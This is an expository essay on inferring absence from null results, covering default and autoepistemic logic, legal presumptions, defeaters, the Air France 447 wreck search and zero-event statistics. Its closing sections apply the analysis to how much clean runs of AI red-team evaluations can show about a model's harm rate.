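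Reiter published a logic for such cases in 1980. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński (2011), in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, quote his reading of "most birds can fly" as an instruction to infer that a given bird can fly "in the absence of any information to the contrary". He wrote such rules in the form

A(x) : M B(x) / B(x)

where M means "it is consistent to assume that". The rule means that if x is an A, and nothing known conflicts with x being a B, one may conclude that x is a B. Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default*, counted the closed-world assumption as one kind of default reasoning.

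Suppose the traveller's timetable comes from an agency that occasionally forgets a route. She can no longer assume that the timetable is complete, but she can conclude by default that a missing route does not exist, unless she has information to the contrary. This default is reasonable because most of the missing routes do not exist. If her friend says that he flew a missing route, she can no longer apply the default to that route, but she can still apply it to the others.

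Some news should stop her from drawing the conclusion even though it doesn't contradict it. If she learns that the timetable is two years old, she can still consistently assume that there is no flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, so the rule still permits that conclusion. To prevent this, she has to add to the rule the condition that it is consistent to assume the timetable is current. Denecker and colleagues describe a similar repair. Suppose that most Republicans are hawks, most Quakers are doves, and all Quakers are Republicans. The default about Republicans then needs an extra condition so that it doesn't apply to Quakers. Information can therefore block a default rule only if it contradicts the rule's conclusion or the rule's author anticipated it.

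Defaults can also conflict. Richard Nixon was a Republican, which by default makes him a hawk, and a Quaker, which by default makes him a dove. If some Quakers are not Republicans, neither default takes priority, and Reiter's logic produces two sets of conclusions, one in which Nixon is a hawk and one in which he is a dove. Denecker and colleagues think it more reasonable to draw neither conclusion, since at least one of the defaults must be wrong about him. The traveller faces the same kind of conflict if her usually complete timetable omits the flight and a usually accurate airport website shows it.

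### The older brother

Moore (1985), in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic*, set out to model how an ideally rational person reasons about his own beliefs. He gave the example of believing that he had no older brother because he believed he would know about one if he had one, and he knew of none. His parents had never mentioned that he didn't have one, and he had not inferred it from other evidence. He contrasted this with default reasoning, in which he might conclude that he was probably an eldest son because he had graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and most of its graduates are eldest sons.

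Moore called reasoning of the older-brother type autoepistemic. In his notation, LP means "I believe P". If P is "I have an older brother", the argument is:

P → LP (if I had an older brother, I would believe that I had one)

not LP (I do not believe that I have one)

therefore not P.

This argument has the same form as the one about rain on a tin roof, and its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The traveller reasons this way if she claims that her timetable would have shown this particular flight. A belief about the completeness of her own information entitles her to that conclusion.

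If Moore had found a birth certificate for an earlier son, he would have come to believe P. The premise "not LP" ("I do not believe P") would then have been false, and the argument would have failed. Whether such a premise is true depends on what the speaker believes at the time, and Moore compared it to "I am hungry", which can be true when one person says it and false when another does. He therefore denied that autoepistemic reasoning is defeasible, reserving that word for inferences whose premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. His example is still defeasible in the broader sense that new information could make him withdraw the conclusion.

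His distinction is still useful after a mistake. Suppose 95 percent of the routes missing from the agency's timetable do not exist, but the flight to Toulouse turns out to be one of the 5 percent that do. If the traveller relied on the default that most missing routes do not exist, her premise is still true and she can go on using it. If she claimed that the timetable would have shown this flight, she was wrong about the timetable and should ask what else it leaves out.

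Denecker and colleagues argue that Reiter's default rules, despite their name, express claims of Moore's type. Taken literally, the rule about birds means that any bird not known to be flightless can fly, which is false if even one bird is flightless without the reasoner knowing it. "Most birds can fly" would still be true. So someone who writes such a rule after a failed search may be claiming much more than that such searches usually succeed.

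### Would I have known?

Walton applies the same pattern to everyday argument in his account of arguments from ignorance. In *On the Absence of Evidence*, a study of legal reasoning, Tuzet discusses a version that Walton published with two colleagues in 2008. Put informally, the argument is that if A were true, people would know it; they do not know it; so A is not true. In another version, Walton weakened the first premise to what one would "normally expect" if A were true, and the conclusion to "plausibly not A".

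Tuzet asks how to read the first premise. It could mean that, if A were true, people would know it after a complete investigation, which is easy to accept but helps only someone who has carried out such an investigation. It could also mean that people would know A here and now, which fits how they argue but gives no guarantee. A more useful reading lies between these two: people would know A after the search that has been made. Tuzet imagines looking for a man called Robert behind the door, under the bed and inside the wardrobe. Failing to find him supports the conclusion that he is not in the room, but doesn't show whether he is next door.

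Often people haven't searched for evidence and rely only on memory. The psychologist Allan Collins and his colleagues studied this in 1975, while working on SCHOLAR, a program that taught South American geography. If someone is asked whether Guyana is a major rubber producer, she might answer no because she knows the continent's main producers and has never heard that Guyana is one. This inference is reasonable only if she knows the subject well and the fact is important enough that she would have learned it. She could not conclude in the same way that Guyana has no rubber trees. In experiments reported in 1981, Dedre Gentner and Collins found that people were more willing to reject an unfamiliar claim when it concerned something important and when they knew more about the subject.

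Knowing a subject well makes a person more likely to recall a claim about it if the claim is true, and so does the claim's importance. Both raise the detection rate of her memory. But she has to estimate that rate herself, and if she overrates her expertise, she will be too quick to reject claims she has not heard of.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined cases in which people rely on others to discover and report facts, as when someone says, "If that were true I would have heard about it by now." This reasoning requires what Goldberg calls coverage. There must be a source, such as a newspaper, that would have discovered the fact and reported it reliably. Enough time must have passed for it to do so, and the report must have been likely to reach the person relying on its absence.

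A Vancouver travel agent who reads the trade press every day can treat not having heard of a new flight to Toulouse as evidence that it did not begin last year. She cannot reason this way about a flight the airline announced an hour ago, or when she has just spent three weeks hiking without a telephone. She also cannot infer that the airline has no plans for such a flight, since it would probably keep them secret. Her own memory may be the same in all these cases, but the chance that other people would have found the information and passed it on differs.

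### Presumptions imposed by rule

Sometimes a claim must be treated as false even though the lack of evidence gives little reason to believe it is false. Tuzet separates conclusions about what is plausibly true from normative conclusions about what people should treat as true. The presumption of innocence is normative, so a court that acquits for lack of evidence treats the defendant as innocent without having to believe that he is. The presumption doesn't depend on most defendants being innocent, so statistics showing that most were guilty would not overturn it.

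A presumption and a belief therefore respond differently to new evidence. A juror who began with no opinion might come to think the defendant is 70 percent likely to be guilty. Her belief has changed a great deal, but where the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, she should still acquit. That standard determines how much evidence it takes to displace the presumption.

Tuzet's example of silicone breast implants shows why such rules can be necessary. If nobody has tested the implants, the lack of proof is no reason to believe that they are safe or unsafe. A regulator still has to decide whether surgeons may use them, and can do so by requiring one side to prove its case. Requiring the manufacturer to prove safety would keep untested implants off the market without establishing that they are harmful.

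Some legal rules combine a presumption with an inference about the facts. Under the *McDonnell Douglas* rule in American employment law, a job applicant can establish an initial case of racial discrimination by showing that he was qualified and that the employer chose someone of another race. If the employer then offers no evidence of a different reason, the applicant wins. Tuzet, following the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, notes that an employer with an innocent reason could easily have produced evidence of it. The employer's silence is therefore some evidence of discrimination, as well as a failure to meet a legal requirement.

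Courts can also decline to draw an inference from missing evidence. After the US government found a marijuana field on Robert Fuesting's land, he wanted his banker and his attorney to testify that his accounts and tax returns showed no large sums of money. The judge excluded the testimony because the lack of large sums had too many other plausible explanations. A drug dealer might well keep his money out of the bank, so the lack of it in Fuesting's accounts was weak evidence that he was not a dealer.

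### What a mistake would cost

Someone who has to act on a null result also needs to know how probable the absence must be before they accept it. Tuzet quotes the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wrote in 1936 that once tests have confirmed a statement to some degree, it is "a matter of practical decision" whether that degree is high enough to accept it. The decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

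Let *p* be the probability that a danger is present, after taking account of the null result. Acting as if the danger were absent is a mistake if it is present, at a cost of C₁. Holding back is a mistake if the danger is absent, at a cost of C₂, the cost of needless delay. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of going ahead is *p*C₁ and the expected cost of holding back is (1 − *p*)C₂. Going ahead is therefore reasonable when

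*p*C₁ ≤ (1 − *p*)C₂

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)C₁ gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) ≤ C₂ / C₁

The left side is the posterior odds of danger, the odds after taking the evidence into account. The right side is 1/L, where L is how many times worse a missed danger is than a needless delay. One may therefore act as if the danger were absent once the posterior odds are at most 1/L. The preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to the release of AI models.

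The engineer with the better gas detector began with odds of 1 to 4 that a main was leaking, and a silent test reduced them to 1 to 20. Suppose she must decide whether to leave the main alone until next month's inspection, and a missed leak would cost ten times as much as digging up the street for nothing. She can leave it if the odds of a leak are below 1 to 10, and they are. Silence from the poor detector lowered the odds only to about 1 to 4.4, which would not have been enough.

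Now suppose a contractor asks her whether he may weld beside the same main. She judges a missed leak 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay, because it could cause an explosion. The threshold is now 1 to 1,000, and the odds of a leak are 1 to 20, far above it, so she should tell him to wait. Her evidence has not changed, and she still thinks there is a 4.8 percent chance of a leak. She can consistently accept that the main is sound for scheduling inspections but not for welding.

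Because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, the rule also gives the strength of evidence that a decision requires. The likelihood ratio of the null result must be no greater than

1 / (L × prior odds)

For welding, this threshold is 1 / (1,000 × 1/4), or 1/250, so the better detector's silence, with a likelihood ratio of 1/5, is far too weak. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe AI model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and begins with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator would need a null result with a likelihood ratio of 1/100 or less. How many clean tests that takes depends on how often an unsafe model would show the harm in testing.

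The rule can also help identify what people disagree about. Suppose a developer and a regulator agree, after testing, that the odds of a dangerous capability are 1 to 50. The developer sets L at 10 and wants to release the model, while the regulator sets it at 100 and wants to wait. They disagree about L rather than the test results, so repeating the tests would be an indirect way to resolve the dispute. At these odds, release is reasonable if L is 50 or less, so they only need to agree on whether L is above 50. That may still be difficult, because a developer bears much of the losses from delay while the public may bear most of the harm.

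The calculation leaves out the option of testing further before deciding, which may be better than either choice when another test would take few resources. It also treats the decision as made only once, but going ahead is reasonable only while the odds remain below the threshold. If a later finding put the odds of a dangerous capability at 1 to 5, even the developer who set L at 10 should withdraw the model.

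## What should reverse a conclusion of absence

After her detector stayed silent at a gas main, the engineer lowered the probability of a leak from 20 percent to 4.8 percent. If a repair crew then digs up the main and finds gas escaping from a cracked joint, she should believe there is a leak despite the silence. If the workshop instead tells her that the detector had a dead sensor that day and could not have gone off anywhere, she should stop relying on the silence. But she has learned nothing about whether the main is leaking, so the probability of a leak goes back to 20 percent, where it stood before the test.

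The American philosopher John Pollock named these two kinds of news. The crew's discovery is a rebutting defeater, new information that supports the opposite conclusion. The dead sensor is an undercutting defeater, new information that breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion. In Pollock's own example, a visitor to a factory sees red-looking widgets and concludes that they are red. The superintendent then tells him that red light is shining on them. They would look red under that light even if they were white, so he has lost his reason for thinking they are red, but he has not gained a reason for thinking they are some other colour.

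### How far the news should move belief

Let H be the hypothesis that the main leaks, ¬E the detector's silence, and N the news that arrives afterwards. The odds of a leak, given both the silence and the news, are

prior odds × [P(N | H) / P(N | ¬H)] × [P(¬E | H, N) / P(¬E | ¬H, N)]

The middle fraction measures how strongly the news alone points to a leak, and the right one measures how much the silence counts once the engineer knows the news. Before the news arrived, the silence multiplied her odds by 0.2.

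If sensors die equally often at leaking and intact mains, a dead sensor is not evidence for or against a leak, so the middle fraction is 1. The right-hand fraction is also 1, because a dead sensor is silent whether or not the main leaks. That leaves only the prior odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent.

If the crew has really seen the leak, P(N | ¬H) is zero and the probability of a leak is 1. Most sightings are less certain. Suppose the news is that a second detector went off at the same main. It has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. The alarm multiplies the odds of a leak by 80, and the earlier silence still multiplies them by 0.2. The odds are then 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. Without the earlier silence they would have been 20 to 1, or about 95 percent. A fallible sighting can therefore outweigh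 a null result, but the null result still lowers the probability of a leak.

Undercutting defeaters also vary in strength. McGrath notes in *Undercutting Defeat* that defeat includes partial as well as complete loss of support. If the workshop had found only a weak battery, which cut the detection rate from 0.8 to 0.5, the silence would still halve the odds of a leak. The probability of a leak would rise from 4.8 to about 11 percent rather than return to 20 percent.

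### Covered tracks and a coarse net

The engineer returned to 20 percent because the sensor was no more likely to die at a leaking main than at an intact one. Suppose instead that escaping gas can poison the sensor, so that it dies in 10 percent of tests at leaking mains and 2 percent of tests at intact ones. Learning that the sensor is dead then multiplies the odds of a leak by 5, from 1:4 to 5:4. The probability of a leak is now about 56 percent, so she should be more worried than she was before she tested anything.

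Something similar can happen when a person hides the traces. At Stephens's cabin, knowing that a friend covers up bear tracks only undercuts the evidence of smooth snow, which no longer counts for or against a bear. If his host thought there was a 10 percent chance that a bear came last night, she should still think so after seeing the smooth snow.

But suppose she finds broom marks in the snow. Her friend would leave them on 90 percent of mornings after a bear's visit, and on 10 percent of other mornings, when he sweeps for some other reason. The marks multiply the odds of a bear by 9, from 1 to 9 to even, so she should think it as likely as not that a bear came, even though she found no tracks. If her friend swept every morning, the marks would not change the odds. Signs of concealment are evidence of presence only to the extent that people conceal more often when they have something to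 hide.

She also needs some sign of concealment besides the missing tracks. Earl Warren had no such sign when he testified about sabotage.

A search can also miss things because of its design, even when nobody is hiding anything. In *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), the British astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who studies sea life with a net of two-inch mesh. After many hauls, the scientist concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. An onlooker objects that the sea has plenty of smaller creatures and that the net cannot catch them. If there are smaller creatures, the scientist's conclusion is false. The objection about the mesh undercuts his conclusion even if nobody has ever seen a smaller creature, because the net would come up without them whether or not they existed.

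The mesh discredits only some of what the scientist inferred from his hauls. If he had also never caught a fish longer than three feet, that would still be evidence that such fish are rare in those waters, since none could have slipped through.

Eddington's scientist replies that anything his net cannot catch is outside his subject, and so is not a fish. Eddington had some sympathy with this, because he thought some laws of physics reflect the methods of physicists in the same way. But the scientist keeps his conclusion only by restricting it to the creatures that this net can catch, and he could have reached that conclusion just by measuring the mesh.

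### When the defeater is itself defeated

The next day the workshop rings the engineer again to say that someone had mixed up two serial numbers and the dead sensor belonged to another instrument. She no longer has a reason to distrust the silence, so the probability of a leak returns to 4.8 percent, and she does not have to repeat the test. Philosophers call this reinstatement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* uses the term "defeater-defeater" for information like the workshop's correction.

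Reinstatement restores only the support that the defeated objection had removed. If the engineer had meanwhile discovered that she had tested the wrong street, the correction about the serial numbers would not restore her conclusion, because she had used a working detector on a different main.

The engineer can get this right only if she remembers what each conclusion was based on. The philosopher Scott Sturgeon argued that an undercutting defeater has force only when combined with a belief about where the original belief came from. On this view, the dead sensor matters to her only because she knows that she relied on it. Other philosophers deny that rebutting and undercutting defeaters differ so deeply. Either way, if she had written "no leak" beside forty streets without noting which instrument she used, she would not know which entries to cross out.

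*A Truth Maintenance System*, a 1979 paper by the computer scientist Jon Doyle, describes a program that does this bookkeeping. The program stores every belief with its justifications. A justification can list beliefs that must be present and others that must be missing. For example, the belief "no leak in Mill Street" might require the belief that the detector there was silent and the lack of any belief that the detector was dead.

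Doyle's program marks a belief "in" if it has at least one valid justification, and "out" if it has none. When the workshop reports a dead sensor, the program marks "no leak in Mill Street" as out, along with anything that depended on that belief alone, such as a plan to skip the next inspection. When the workshop withdraws its report, both come back in. Marking a belief out does not mark it false, so after the workshop's first call, neither "leak in Mill Street" nor "no leak in Mill Street" would be in. This corresponds to the engineer's return to 20 percent.

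If the crew finds a leak in Mill Street, the program has two contradictory beliefs. It traces their justifications back to the underlying assumptions and retracts one of those assumptions. An obvious candidate is the assumption that the detector was working, and retracting it also affects the program's conclusions about other streets.

Suppose the engineer had thought there was a 5 percent chance that her detector was faulty, with a detection rate of only 0.1. A faulty detector is much more likely to miss a leak, so the miss in Mill Street raises the probability of a fault to about 19 percent. The probability of a leak then rises from about 5.5 to about 7.7 percent at every other main where the same detector was silent. Finding the leak in Mill Street therefore rebuts her conclusion about that main and slightly undercuts her conclusions about the others.

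In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published an influential theory of belief revision, or how a rational person should change her beliefs. They distinguished contraction, in which she drops a belief without adopting its opposite, from revision, in which she accepts a new belief and drops just enough old ones to stay consistent. The crew's discovery requires revision, because she should accept that there is a leak and stop believing that there is none. The dead sensor requires contraction, because she should stop believing that there is no leak without concluding that there is one.

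But she could remain consistent without making that contraction, because "the detector was dead" does not contradict "there is no leak". Similarly, the news that the timetable was two years old did not contradict the traveller's default conclusion about flights. A person who stored only her beliefs, and not her reasons for them, could accept the news about the detector and still believe that there was no leak.

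### The search for Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The wreck had to lie within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last automatically reported position, an area of more than 17,000 square kilometres, according to *Sea Search Operations* (2012), published by the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA). Each of the two flight recorders carried a beacon designed to emit sound signals for about forty days after touching water. Starting on 10 June, two ships towed underwater microphones along the expected flight path for 31 days but detected no beacon.

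Sonar searches of the sea floor in August 2009 and the spring of 2010 failed too. In July 2010 the BEA asked a team of analysts to work out where the wreck was most likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes their method, which applies the engineer's calculation to thousands of places at once. They represented the possible locations by 75,000 points of equal weight. For each point, they estimated the probability that a given search would have found the wreck if it were there, and multiplied the point's weight by 1 minus that probability. They then rescaled the weights to add up to 1.

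The team estimated that the ships had a 90 percent chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres of their path, and that each of the two beacons had an 80 percent chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of detecting at least one was 92 percent. If they were mounted so close together that both would survive or both would fail, it was 72 percent. The team averaged the two figures, counting the lower one three times as heavily, and got 77 percent. A place the ships had covered therefore kept only 23 percent of its weight before the rescaling.

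The wreck was in one of those places. The BEA later calculated that a microphone had passed about 2,350 metres from one of the beacons on 22 June 2009 and about 2,000 metres from it the next day, close enough in theory for an operator to hear it. Hearing nothing lowered the estimated probability that the wreck was in the area where it actually lay. This was reasonable, because a search with a 77 percent detection rate had found nothing there.

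The team was more sceptical about the search for floating debris. Aircraft and ships took almost six days to find any, which seemed very unlikely if they had searched as well as the team assumed. The analysts therefore assigned a 70 percent probability that the search had been ineffective for most of that time, for unknown reasons. So even a place where an effective search would certainly have found debris kept at least 70 percent of its weight.

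The team also had doubts about the beacons. Stone (2011), in *In Search of Air France Flight 447*, says that beacons had been highly reliable in past crashes, so it was very unlikely that both had failed. Tests at sea had also indicated that the microphones worked. The team nevertheless drew a second map on the assumption that neither beacon had worked, leaving the beacon search out of the calculation and keeping the others in. *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*, an earlier paper by the same team, gives the underwater searches a combined 58 percent chance of finding the wreck with the beacon search included and 29 percent without it.

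The second map showed a high probability for an area near the centre of the circle. Dead beacons are not evidence for any particular location, so the case for looking there depended on other evidence, including a study of nine earlier accidents in which crews had lost control at cruising altitude. All nine aircraft had come down within 20 nautical miles, adjusted for altitude, of the point where the emergency began.

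The BEA began a new search on 25 March 2011, working outwards from the centre of the circle using sonar on underwater vehicles. It left out the areas where earlier sonar searches had found nothing. Those results could stand, because doubts about the beacons were no reason to distrust the sonar. On 2 April, almost two years after the crash, the sonar showed a cluster of echoes, and photographs confirmed the next day that it was the wreck. It lay about 3,900 metres deep, 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position.

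Stone and colleagues later wrote that they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and of each location together, instead of drawing two maps. In his *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), Stone adds that this would also have given them the probability that the beacons had failed.

As a simplified example of such a calculation, imagine 100 crashes. In 50 of them, the wreck lies in the area the ships covered. Both beacons are dead in 16 of the 100, the proportion implied by the team's survival estimates, with eight of these crashes in each area. The sonar search covers all of the other area and finds 90 percent of the wrecks there. The table gives the number of crashes that would still fit the results after each search.

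| | Before any search | After no beacon is heard | After sonar finds nothing in the other area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered area, beacons dead | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Covered area, a beacon working | 42 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Other area, beacons dead | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Other area, a beacon working | 42 | 42 | 4.2 |
| Probability that the wreck is in the covered area | 50% | 19% | 70% |
| Probability that both beacons are dead | 16% | 26% | 53% |

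The silence lowers the probability of the covered area from 50 to 19 percent. If the analysts learned that the beacons were dead, the probability would return to 50 percent, for the same reason that the engineer's estimate returned to 20. Even without that news, finding nothing with sonar in the other area would make the covered area more probable and dead beacons a likely explanation for the silence. The real change would have been smaller, because the sonar searches of 2009 and 2010 had covered only part of the remaining sea floor.

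The statistician Alan Welsh writes in his *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out areas that had already been searched. Stone and colleagues claim that the failure to plan the 2010 search by Bayesian methods delayed the discovery by up to a year, but Welsh points out that the planners of the earlier searches may also have had different information and beliefs, which could matter more than their choice of technique.

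It is still not certain why nobody heard the beacons. Stone and colleagues report that the one recovered beacon produced no signal when the BEA connected it to a fresh battery, and they infer that both beacons had probably failed in the crash. The BEA calls its examination "not conclusive" because it took place more than two years after the accident. Nobody found the other beacon. The ships did not record the raw sound from their microphones, so nobody can check whether an operator missed a faint signal.

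The search also included a false detection. On 6 May 2010 the French defence ministry announced that recordings made the previous summer by a submarine, the *Émeraude*, contained two signals resembling those of a beacon. This seemed to contradict the earlier conclusion that nobody had detected one. The BEA interrupted its planned search and sent a ship to the area, where it searched about 300 square kilometres between 7 and 12 May and found nothing. Further analysis by the navy then disproved both detections and showed that noise had probably affected the recordings. This restored the earlier conclusion, and the ship returned to its original plan. The wreck was later found 40 nautical miles from where the signals had seemed to come from.

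### Doubts that should change nothing

A colleague might tell the engineer that her detector could have missed a leak. Her estimate already accounts for this, because 4.8 percent is the probability that there is a leak and the detector missed it. If she raised the estimate each time she was reminded, she would be counting the same fact more than once. The colleague could have made the remark just as easily about an intact main, and it does not change the detection rate. To change her mind, he would need something more specific, such as a smell of gas in the street or a log showing that the detector was switched off.

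The mere possibility of error matters only if she had overlooked it. Suppose she had never considered that a sensor can die, and then learns that one in a hundred does. Her detection rate should have been 0.792 instead of 0.8, so the probability of a leak is 4.9 percent instead of 4.8. She should correct the figure but has no reason to abandon the conclusion. The Air France analysts allowed far more for unknown failures in the search for debris, but they had evidence for doing so, because almost six days without a find were hard to explain if the search was working.

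Even a real leak does not always show that an earlier conclusion was wrong. If the engineer's test found no leak in a main on Monday and the crew finds one on Thursday, the pipe may have cracked on Wednesday. She should now believe that the main leaks, but she should find out when the pipe cracked before she blames the detector.

The mere possibility of a mistake is not enough to withdraw a conclusion of absence. No real search has a detection rate of exactly 1, so by that standard no search could support such a conclusion. The BEA could not have left out the areas its sonar had already covered, and would have had to start again from the beginning in 2011.

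## What a run of clean tests can and cannot rule out

The team whose model failed to break into a practice computer network in all two hundred trials can calculate how high the model's harm rate could be before that result would be surprising. The harm rate is the share of trials, under a stated procedure and scoring rule, in which a model produces the harmful behaviour. The team cannot conclude from these trials that the model will never break in.

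### The highest harm rate a clean run allows

If the harm rate is *p*, a single trial is clean with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for the others, *n* trials in a row are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team can dismiss a harm rate of 5 percent, because a run of two hundred clean trials would then happen only about once in 28,500 attempts, but it cannot dismiss a rate of 1 percent, at which such a run would happen 13 percent of the time.

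Statisticians usually draw the line at a probability of 5 percent. The upper bound on the harm rate is then the value of *p* for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is 1.49 percent for 200 clean trials. For 520, the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, it is 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 5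 percent. The rule works well for more than 30 trials, but for 10 trials it gives 30 percent when the exact bound is 26 percent.

The bound is not an estimate of the harm rate, since a model that never misbehaves would also pass all 520 trials. It also doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that the harm rate is below 0.57 percent, because that probability depends on what the team believed before the test. If the team began by treating all harm rates as equally likely, it could be 95 percent sure that the rate is below 0.57 percent. With Jeffreys' prior, a standard alternative that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, that limit would be 0.37 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such supposedly neutral starting points can give conflicting results, and recommends using whatever information is available.

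Adding the upper bounds for separate harms also makes the total too pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. A developer who tests for ten harms, with 520 clean trials for each, might add the ten 95 percent bounds and report that the rates could total 5.7 percent. But if all ten rates were at their upper bounds, 5,200 clean trials would be very unlikely. The 95 percent bound on the sum of the rates is only about 0.58 percent.

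Even a low bound can leave room for a lot of harm once the public starts using a model. At a rate of 0.57 percent, a million conversations would include about 5,700 harmful ones.

### Trials that are too small

If a model produces a harm once in 1,000 trials, it has a 59 percent chance of getting through 520 trials without producing it. The test's power, or chance of detecting that harm, is therefore only 41 percent. Medical researchers have long had the same problem with small drug trials. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between treatments. The word suggests the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to show there is one.

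One trial compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, for bleeding veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but studied only 100, and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. With so few patients, they had a 5 percent chance of a significant result if the difference they were looking for existed, and the same chance, at the usual significance level, if there was no difference. Their null result was therefore about equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of about 0.95/0.95, or 1), so it was no evidence either way. Their 95 percent confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

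Small trials can also delay a useful treatment. Altman and Bland describe an overview of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, after heart attacks. Only five of the trials had found a significant effect, but all 24 together showed a 22 percent reduction in deaths. Their later letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), criticised the conclusion drawn from another trial that removing children's adenoids does not prevent ear infections. That trial's confidence interval was compatible with an absolute reduction in risk of 18 percent.

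A recent trial of AI assistance had the same weakness. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in summer 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters turned off. The main outcome was how many completed three tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

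Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three. The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with AI help cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues say that the trial was underpowered. They had assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would succeed, but the tasks proved much harder. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. With a significance level of 5 percent, the likelihood ratio of a non-significant result for a doubling against no effect is 0.64/0.95, or 0.67. Someone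 who thought these two equally likely should therefore lower the probability of a doubling only to 40 percent. For a tripling, the ratio is 0.28 and the probability falls to 22 percent. The exact counts give somewhat more information than the non-significant result alone, but not much, because there were only nine successes in total.

Other measurements in the trial pointed towards some benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than one planned in advance. They conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion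 of complex procedures. That accurately describes what happened in the laboratory, but the interval for the main result does not rule out a substantial increase. The trial also tested mid-2025 models with users who had received four hours of training, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

### How far a clean run moves the odds

An upper bound shows which harm rates are consistent with a clean run, but anyone deciding on a release also needs to know how much the run should change their belief. Kaur's preprint, from the company laboratory APIsec Research Labs, calculates this for tests of AI models. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and a reader can check it with a calculator.

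Suppose the model either has an elevated harm rate, *p*, or an acceptable one, which Kaur sets at half of *p*. The likelihood ratio of *n* clean trials is

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

If the elevated rate is 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 trials has a likelihood ratio of 0.073, which divides the odds of elevated risk by about 14. If the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, which lowers the odds by only about 23%. The evidence is weaker in the second case because even the riskier model passes more often when the harm is rarer.

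The table gives the number of clean trials that each conclusion requires, according to Kaur. The first row follows from the upper bound. The other rows compare the elevated rate with half that rate.

| Conclusion from a clean run | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The upper bound is no higher than this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of elevated risk fall to a half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
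| The odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The last row applies to Kaur's regulator, who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay. For harms that occur once in 100 trials, the regulator needs 915 clean trials, which testers can easily run. For harms that occur once in 1,000 trials, the regulator needs more than four times as many prompts as the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed, which has 2,100. If testers can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean run cannot even halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. For such harms, Kaur advises testers to stop enlarging the test and look for other kinds of evidence.

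These numbers depend heavily on the rival hypothesis. With an elevated rate of 1 in 100, 915 clean trials divide the odds that a model has that rate by 100 if the alternative is a model with half the rate. They divide the odds by almost 10,000 if the alternative is a model that never does harm, because such a model is certain to pass, but by only 2.5 if the alternative is a model with nine tenths of the elevated rate, because the two models' chances of passing are much closer. A developer who reports that a clean run is strong evidence of safety should therefore say which hypothesis the run counts against and which it supports.

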